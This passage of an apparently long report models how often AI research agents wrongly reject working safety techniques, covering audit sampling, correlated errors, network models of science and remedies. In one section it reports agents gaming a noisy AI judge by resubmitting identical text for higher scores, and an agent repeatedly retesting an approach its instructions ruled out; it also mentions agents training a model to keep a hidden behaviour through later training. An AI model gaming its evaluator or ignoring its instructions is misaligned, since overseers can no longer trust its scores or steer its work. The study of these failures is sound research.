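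Random audits are also quite likely to find no errors when some exist. If eight of the 170 nulls are false negatives and auditing a false negative has an 80% chance of exposing it, 30 random audits would find none of them about 29% of the time. Results from several programmes can be combined if the agents, the tests and the kinds of direction have stayed much the same.

### Weighting the results

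A laboratory can audit risky nulls more often and still estimate its overall error rate if it knows each null's chance of selection. It weights each error it finds by one divided by that chance, a method called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. An error in a null with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four, because it represents about three other errors in nulls that the laboratory didn't check. The method fails if some nulls had no chance of selection, because the audited nulls can't represent them.

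Suppose the laboratory can run 60 audits. It checks all 40 suspicious nulls and a random 20 of the other 130. Each error found among the 40 counts as one, because the laboratory was certain to check it. Each error found among the 20 counts as 6.5, which is 130 divided by 20. The last column of the next table divides the weighted estimate by 0.8, assuming the audits catch 80% of errors.

| Errors found | Share of the 60 audits | Weighted share of all 170 nulls | Allowing for missed errors |
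|---|---|---|---|
| 3 suspicious, 0 random | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 3 suspicious, 1 random | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| 3 suspicious, 2 random | 8.3% | 9.4% | 11.8% |

The true rate in this example is 4.7%, so none of these estimates is very close. A single error among the 20 random audits changes the estimate threefold, and about 60% of the time those audits would find no errors. Weighting corrects for checking suspicious nulls more often, but not for the small random sample.

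If the laboratory wanted only the best estimate, it would check fewer suspicious nulls. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares ways to divide an audit of AI outputs among groups with different confidence levels. One of them, Neyman allocation, gives each group a share of the audits proportional to its size multiplied by how much its members vary. With 30 audits and the assumed error rates, ten would go to suspicious nulls and 20 to others. Because the laboratory would have to guess those rates beforehand, it should also check at least one null in every group, as the paper requires.

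### Splitting the budget between ranked and random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run both kinds of audit. It examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits returns that look likely to be wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Every method chose at random for the first two years.

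| Method | Tax recovered | Average error in the estimate of unreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| The same, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| All chosen at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the error by more than half, and the loss of revenue could have been due to chance. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which Henderson and colleagues designed, gives riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection and then weights the results. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample.

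In the IRS simulation, a random tenth of 600 returns was 60 a year. For a laboratory that re-checks 60 nulls, a tenth is only six, too few to learn much about the other nulls, so it needs a larger random share. A reasonable starting point is 40 audits chosen by rank and 20 chosen at random from all the nulls that the ranking left out, including those that look unimportant.

Twenty random audits can reveal a serious problem that produces no warning signs, though they are too few to measure a low error rate. Suppose that 10% of the 130 unsuspicious nulls were wrong instead of 3.1%. If an audit catches a wrong null 80% of the time, twenty audits would find at least one about 81% of the time, compared with 39% for six. At that error rate, re-checking the remaining 110 nulls would be worth about $3 million after costs, using the middle estimate of $390,000 per technique and assuming the missed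 techniques weren't substitutes for one another.

These 20 audits also sacrifice less than they appear to, because they replace the re-checks at the bottom of the ranked list, which have the lowest expected gains, and can find working directions themselves. If every technique in the invented programme had the same value, the 130 unsuspicious nulls would rank equally, and choosing 20 of them at random would lose nothing. Random selection loses more when values differ widely. A laboratory with a null like A should check it before auditing any at random.

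Random audits also test the ranking. The IRS uses its random audits to train the model that selects returns for targeted audits, and a laboratory could similarly learn which warning signs are associated with errors. If random audits found errors as often as the ranked ones, the signs would be of little use. The laboratory can revise its ranked list as results arrive. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies a similar problem for companies that don't know in advance which AI outputs need human checks. The number of random audits should stay fixed so that the laboratory doesn't stop them too soon after a few early audits that find no errors.

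The split should change with experience and with the size of the budget. After three similar programmes, the laboratory could combine the results of 60 random audits. If these had found no errors, and each audit had an 80% chance of catching an error that was present, the upper limit on the error rate among unsuspicious nulls would be about 6%. The laboratory could then reduce the random share to a tenth, and raise it again whenever it changed its agents or its tests. If the laboratory could afford only ten re-checks, making three of them random would detect a 10% error rate only 22% of the time. It should instead use all ten on the nulls at the top of its ranked list and not claim to know its error rate.

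## How missed directions add up across a research programme

An audit can estimate how many working directions a laboratory has missed, but the harm also depends on which ones. Missing one technique for each of eight problems is usually less serious than missing every technique for the most important problem.

### When the agents miss several directions together

Suppose three directions in the invented programme would each solve the same safety problem, and the agents have the assumed 40% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the same flaw determines all three results, the chance is 40%.

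Real programmes probably fall somewhere in between. The beta-binomial model describes this by letting the chance of a miss vary from problem to problem around its average. If m is the average miss rate and ρ is the correlation between two misses on the same problem, the chance of missing another direction after missing i others is

[m(1 − ρ) + iρ] / [1 − ρ + iρ]

The chance of losing the first direction is 40%. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between losses, the chance of losing the second is 58% if the first is lost, and the chance of losing the third is 68% if the first two are lost. Multiplying the three gives a 16% chance of losing all of them.

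| Errors | None missed | One missed | Two missed | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 6.4% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 33.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Fully shared | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The agents miss 1.2 directions on average in every row. If each technique were useful regardless of the others, the expected loss would also be the same in every row. But if one technique is enough to solve the problem, the laboratory loses only when the agents miss all three. If solving the problem is worth $1 million, the expected loss is $64,000 with independent errors, $157,000 with a correlation of 0.3 and $400,000 with fully shared errors.

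When errors are correlated, trying more approaches gives less protection than it seems to. At a correlation of 0.3, the agents would miss all of ten working approaches 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% for all of four with independent errors.

Across the whole programme, the agents miss eight of the 20 working directions on average, whatever the correlation between misses. If the misses were independent, the agents would miss 15 or more directions about 0.2% of the time. If every pair of misses had a correlation of 0.3, they would miss that many 17% of the time. Correlation would also make unusually good results more common, but these wouldn't make up for the bad ones if the extra techniques did jobs that others already did.

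### How much comfort substitutes provide

The earlier estimate of the cost of abandoning one technique assumed a 70% chance that a substitute would do the same job. Substitutes make it less valuable to recover any one wrongly rejected technique. If the agents wrongly reject one of the three techniques and their errors are independent, there is only a 16% chance that they also missed the other two, so recovering the rejected technique is worth $160,000 instead of $1 million.

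At a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the other two are also missing is 39%, and the rescue is worth $393,000. If errors are fully shared, the rescue is worth the full $1 million. A laboratory that treats each of the other approaches under way as an independent chance of success will therefore re-check too little.

After the screening, the laboratory can replace some of these guesses with results. If every direction for an important problem has produced a null result, the laboratory should give those results higher priority for re-checking.

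One confirmed false negative also makes the other nulls for the same problem somewhat more likely to be wrong. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance that another of them is wrong rises from 4.7% to 6.7%, if the base rate stays at 10%. The increase can be larger when the nulls are known to share a cause, such as an evaluator that couldn't have detected any improvement.

### Losses over several screens

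Many programmes screen a direction more than once, for example on a small model, then on a larger one, then on a wider set of tests. Suppose the laboratory in the invented programme runs three such screens, each with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. Only 21.6% of the working directions pass all three, or about four of the 20.

| Screen | Working directions tested | Working directions rejected | All nulls | Share of nulls that are wrong |
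|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 8 | 170 | 4.7% |
| Second | 12 | 4.8 | 21 | 23% |
| Third | 7.2 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 64% |

Nulls from the later screens are far less trustworthy, because earlier screening has already removed most of the directions that don't work. The second and third screens together produce about 26 nulls, which contain almost as many false negatives as the 170 from the first. The laboratory should therefore re-check the late nulls first. Rescuing a direction that the first screen rejected is also worth less, because that direction has only a 36% chance of passing the other two screens.

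Correlation between the verdicts on the same direction reduces the losses here, because a direction that passes once tends to pass again. At a correlation of 0.3, 34% of the working directions survive, compared with 21.6% when the verdicts are uncorrelated, and fewer of the late null results are wrong.

### Losses over families of ideas

Rejecting an idea can also remove variants that nobody has tested. Suppose three of the five variants in a family work, and the agents drop the whole family if the first variant they test seems to fail. They have a 60% chance of picking a variant that works and a 60% chance of recognising that it works, so they keep the family only 36% of the time.

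Testing two variants before dropping the family would raise this to 61%, and testing three would raise it to 78%. Testing all five would find at least one working variant 94% of the time if errors were independent, or 84% if their correlation were 0.3. The second test adds the most, so a laboratory could require an agent to test two variants before closing a family. It would then have to run a second test on every family that deserves to be closed.

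### Evidence that agents share errors

Arcadia Impact's alignment team runs fleets of research agents and has repeated some of its runs from the beginning. In each run, four to six Claude agents submit findings for a program to score, and they can read one another's work. A run usually lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

In one task, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. The scoring was too easy, so the agents built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. When Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new fleet also concluded that the scoring was too easy, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

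Another pair of runs shared a failure. Arcadia Impact asked the agents to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. The agents noticed that the AI judge's scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. The repeat used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, ran for 16 hours instead of six and had a different number of agents, but its agents did the same. Both fleets also found the same obscure piece of evidence, which was Claude's share of the changes made to a software package for testing AI models.

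These are only two repeats, and both models in the second pair came from Anthropic. The repeats show that separate fleets can choose the same strategies and fall into the same bad habits, but not how often they would wrongly reject the same direction.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect shared errors but don't measure those errors. Research agents may share weights, training data and biases from training. Human reviewers also share biases, and studies often rely on the same methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests a model is safe, that all depend on one unproven theory of how models behave. Someone who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident that the model is safe. Treating ten null results that depend on one benchmark as independent would be the same mistake.

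Such correlations can be hard to find, because results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Steering research, which Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise, also includes judging whether the whole body of work is broad enough. A manager could check each null result separately and miss that one assumption had ruled out an entire approach.

Prime Intellect's speedrun results suggest that agents overlap more in the ideas they propose than in the mistakes they make when testing them. A different model may therefore be more useful for re-checking a rejected idea than for proposing a new one.

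### How a recorded null steers later agents

Agents that start from the same list of failures can share an error even if they use different models. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested a system built around such a list. After each failed attempt, a separate agent writes a short record of what went wrong. Before the next experiment, the research agent must adopt or reject each record and give a reason.

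The records helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6% of a set of scientific programming tasks on its first attempt and the same share when it tried again without a record. With one record of its failure, it passed 36.8%. These percentages are consistent with 38 tasks, which would make the gain only two tasks. On three new problems about a system of wave equations, agents without records solved none, agents with records of successes solved one, and agents with records of failures solved all three.

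These comparisons measure the benefit of keeping records but not the harm from a wrong one. Each record states how far the failure extends, from "local" to "general", and recommends an action, such as abandoning the route. If the agent writing the record calls a local failure general, later agents may avoid a whole family of ideas. They must justify each decision, which gives them a chance to object, but only if the record contains enough detail.

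Agents also ignore records. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tested again. The agent tested it anyway and failed at least six times, explaining each time that the context had changed. That explanation is sometimes right, as it was when Opus 5 returned to β2 in the speedrun, but here the repeated tests only wasted computing time.

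A better record would let later agents judge whether the context has changed. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system of cooperating research agents that stores the observed result separately from the proposed explanation, along with the tested conditions, the remaining uncertainty and links to the evidence. An agent can then accept that a method scored zero without accepting that the idea behind it is wrong.

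### Zollman's models of scientific communities

In philosophy of science, Zollman (2007) simulated how sharing results affects scientists choosing between two options. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, they test whichever option they currently favour, often 1,000 times, and update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. If p is B's success rate when B is the better option, k successes in n trials multiply the odds in its favour by

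(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

Tests of A provide no evidence about B, the better option. Once every scientist favours A, nobody tests B again, so the community abandons it permanently.

Zollman found that communities with more communication agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong option. When everyone sees every result, one unlucky series of tests can turn the whole community against the better option. This is less likely when each scientist hears from only two neighbours, because others are likely to keep testing that option long enough for its advantage to show.

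Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that very confident scientists can protect B in the same way, because a few bad results don't change their minds. But if scientists are both very confident and poorly informed, they may never agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity only for a time.

Stomach ulcers are the usual historical example of a widely shared null result stopping a correct line of research. In 1954, Eddy Palmer published a large study that found no bacteria in the human stomach, and for decades most researchers blamed ulcers on acid. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. However, Palmer's study may have had little effect, because the medical literature from the decade before it suggests that researchers had already given up on bacteria.

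### How far the models apply

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given B a success rate of 50.1%. With ten scientists running 1,000 tests per round, the advantage of less communication shrank to under two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

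If B succeeds 50.1% of the time, it looks worse than A in about 46% of batches of 1,000 tests. If B succeeds 52.5% of the time, it looks worse in only about 5% of batches, so later results soon correct an unlucky one.

Larger communities also benefited less from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1%, communities in which everyone communicated chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from two neighbours, always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the options are nearly equal, the community is small and each scientist collects little data per round, and that otherwise it just slows the community down.

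A screen of safety techniques could meet all of these conditions. Anthropic's study used five agents per search, its test sets were small, and many useful gains are probably modest. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble the models, and the simulated scientists don't write faulty code or misread their results.

Their paper also offers a better solution than withholding data, which is a strange way to improve decisions when data are scarce. Some members of the community can keep testing the option that looks worse. In a related model, communities with full communication did better than those arranged in a ring when scientists tried the less promising option often enough.

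### Tests with AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 varied how AI agents communicate, and neither showed the simple pattern in Zollman's models. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of an open OpenAI model search a grid for the square with the highest payoff. Each agent saw the choices and payoffs of three others over 15 rounds. The experiment compared eight networks, which differed in how many steps information needed to travel between agents.

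With the standard instructions, the network made no clear difference. The agents started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so they had almost no variety to lose. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to start at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Better-connected groups then did slightly better, as in an earlier experiment with people.

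The agents also copied heavily, choosing a square close to a neighbour's last choice 77% of the time, or 86% with the random start, compared with 54% for people. For agents with the standard instructions, copying was only weakly associated with higher payoffs.

This experiment doesn't directly test Zollman's idea, because the payoffs had no noise. One visit to a square revealed its exact value, so an unlucky result could never turn a group against a good square.

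Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, used a task closer to research, in which agents looked for a formula that fits some data. With 50 model calls per problem, ten separate searches of five calls each did better than one long search on 86 of 100 problems. The average gain corresponds to an error about five times smaller, though the typical gain was much less. But the ten searches beat a simple constant guess on only 38 problems, partly because the main model was small and old.

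Shi and colleagues also compared ways for five agents to communicate. Agents in a ring, each reading one other agent's latest answer, did worse than agents working alone, although a ring was the most reliable arrangement in Zollman's models. The results for full communication were too uncertain to show whether it helped or hurt. Agents working alone produced a median of 8.5 distinct formulas per problem, compared with 7 under full communication and 2 in the ring. However, more variety within a problem didn't consistently lead to a better final answer.

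The effect of full communication depended on how the final answer was chosen. It was about as good as working alone when a program picked the best-fitting formula from everything a team had proposed, but clearly worse when the program could choose only from the last round. The teams may have found good formulas early and then moved away from them, although Shi and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. Keeping every candidate and scoring them all again at the end would be an easy precaution in any screening programme.

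### Remedies and their costs

#### Varied models

Using models from different developers should make errors less correlated. In the example with three working techniques, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the chance of missing all three from 16% to 9%. This only helps if the other models are nearly as good. If adding them also reduced the average sensitivity from 60% to 50%, the chance of missing all three would return to 16%, and the agents would miss more directions overall.

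The speedrun showed very large differences between models, so this is a real loss. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of groups of people and AI agents, reports that diversity among AI agents, as among people, helps up to a point and then does harm. A laboratory can avoid most of the loss by screening with its best model and re-checking with a strong model from another developer.

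#### Separate teams

A laboratory could also divide its agents into teams that don't see one another's verdicts. This prevents one early null result from reaching everyone, but the teams will repeat some of one another's failed experiments, and a good result will take longer to spread. If the teams share a model, a benchmark and a manager, they may still make the same mistakes.

The separation can be temporary. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many successful ways of organising groups work by preserving different solutions for a while before the group agrees. Teams could work separately through the first screen and then share all their results. Giving them different starting points takes almost no effort, although the variety may fade quickly once they communicate, as it did in Anthropic's study.

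#### A protected minority of rejected directions

A laboratory could follow Rosenstock and colleagues' suggestion and reserve some of its budget for directions that look unpromising. Most of this money would go to directions that don't work. If the laboratory in the invented programme protected ten of its 170 nulls at random, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the ten worked. It would do better to protect the strongest rejected direction for each important problem that has no confirmed technique.

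The protection needs an end date. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that measures that preserve diversity can also prevent a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. A safety technique delayed this way could miss the release it was needed for.

Telling agents to explore for longer is a weaker protection. In pilot runs for the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents often settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers set a minimum time for early exploration. The agents in the main runs were still too hasty.

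#### Scheduled reopening

A null result can become outdated when a better model arrives. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, and that it is most informative when people repeat the experiment with newer models.

Suppose the laboratory reopens 20 random null results each time it gets a new model, at the earlier assumed price of $2,000 each. On average, about 0.94 of them would be wrong. Suppose also that the new model finds 60% of the missed directions and wrongly revives 5% of the directions that were correctly rejected. If each recovered technique is worth the earlier $390,000 and has no substitutes, the expected gain after all costs is about $130,000. The laboratory breaks even if the new model finds 24% of the missed directions. A new model with similar training to the old one may find fewer, so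 the laboratory should first test it on seeded positives that the old model missed.

Between scheduled reopenings, the laboratory can block an agent from retesting a direction until one of the reopening conditions attached to its null result is met. That would have stopped the repeated tests of 100 epochs in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*.
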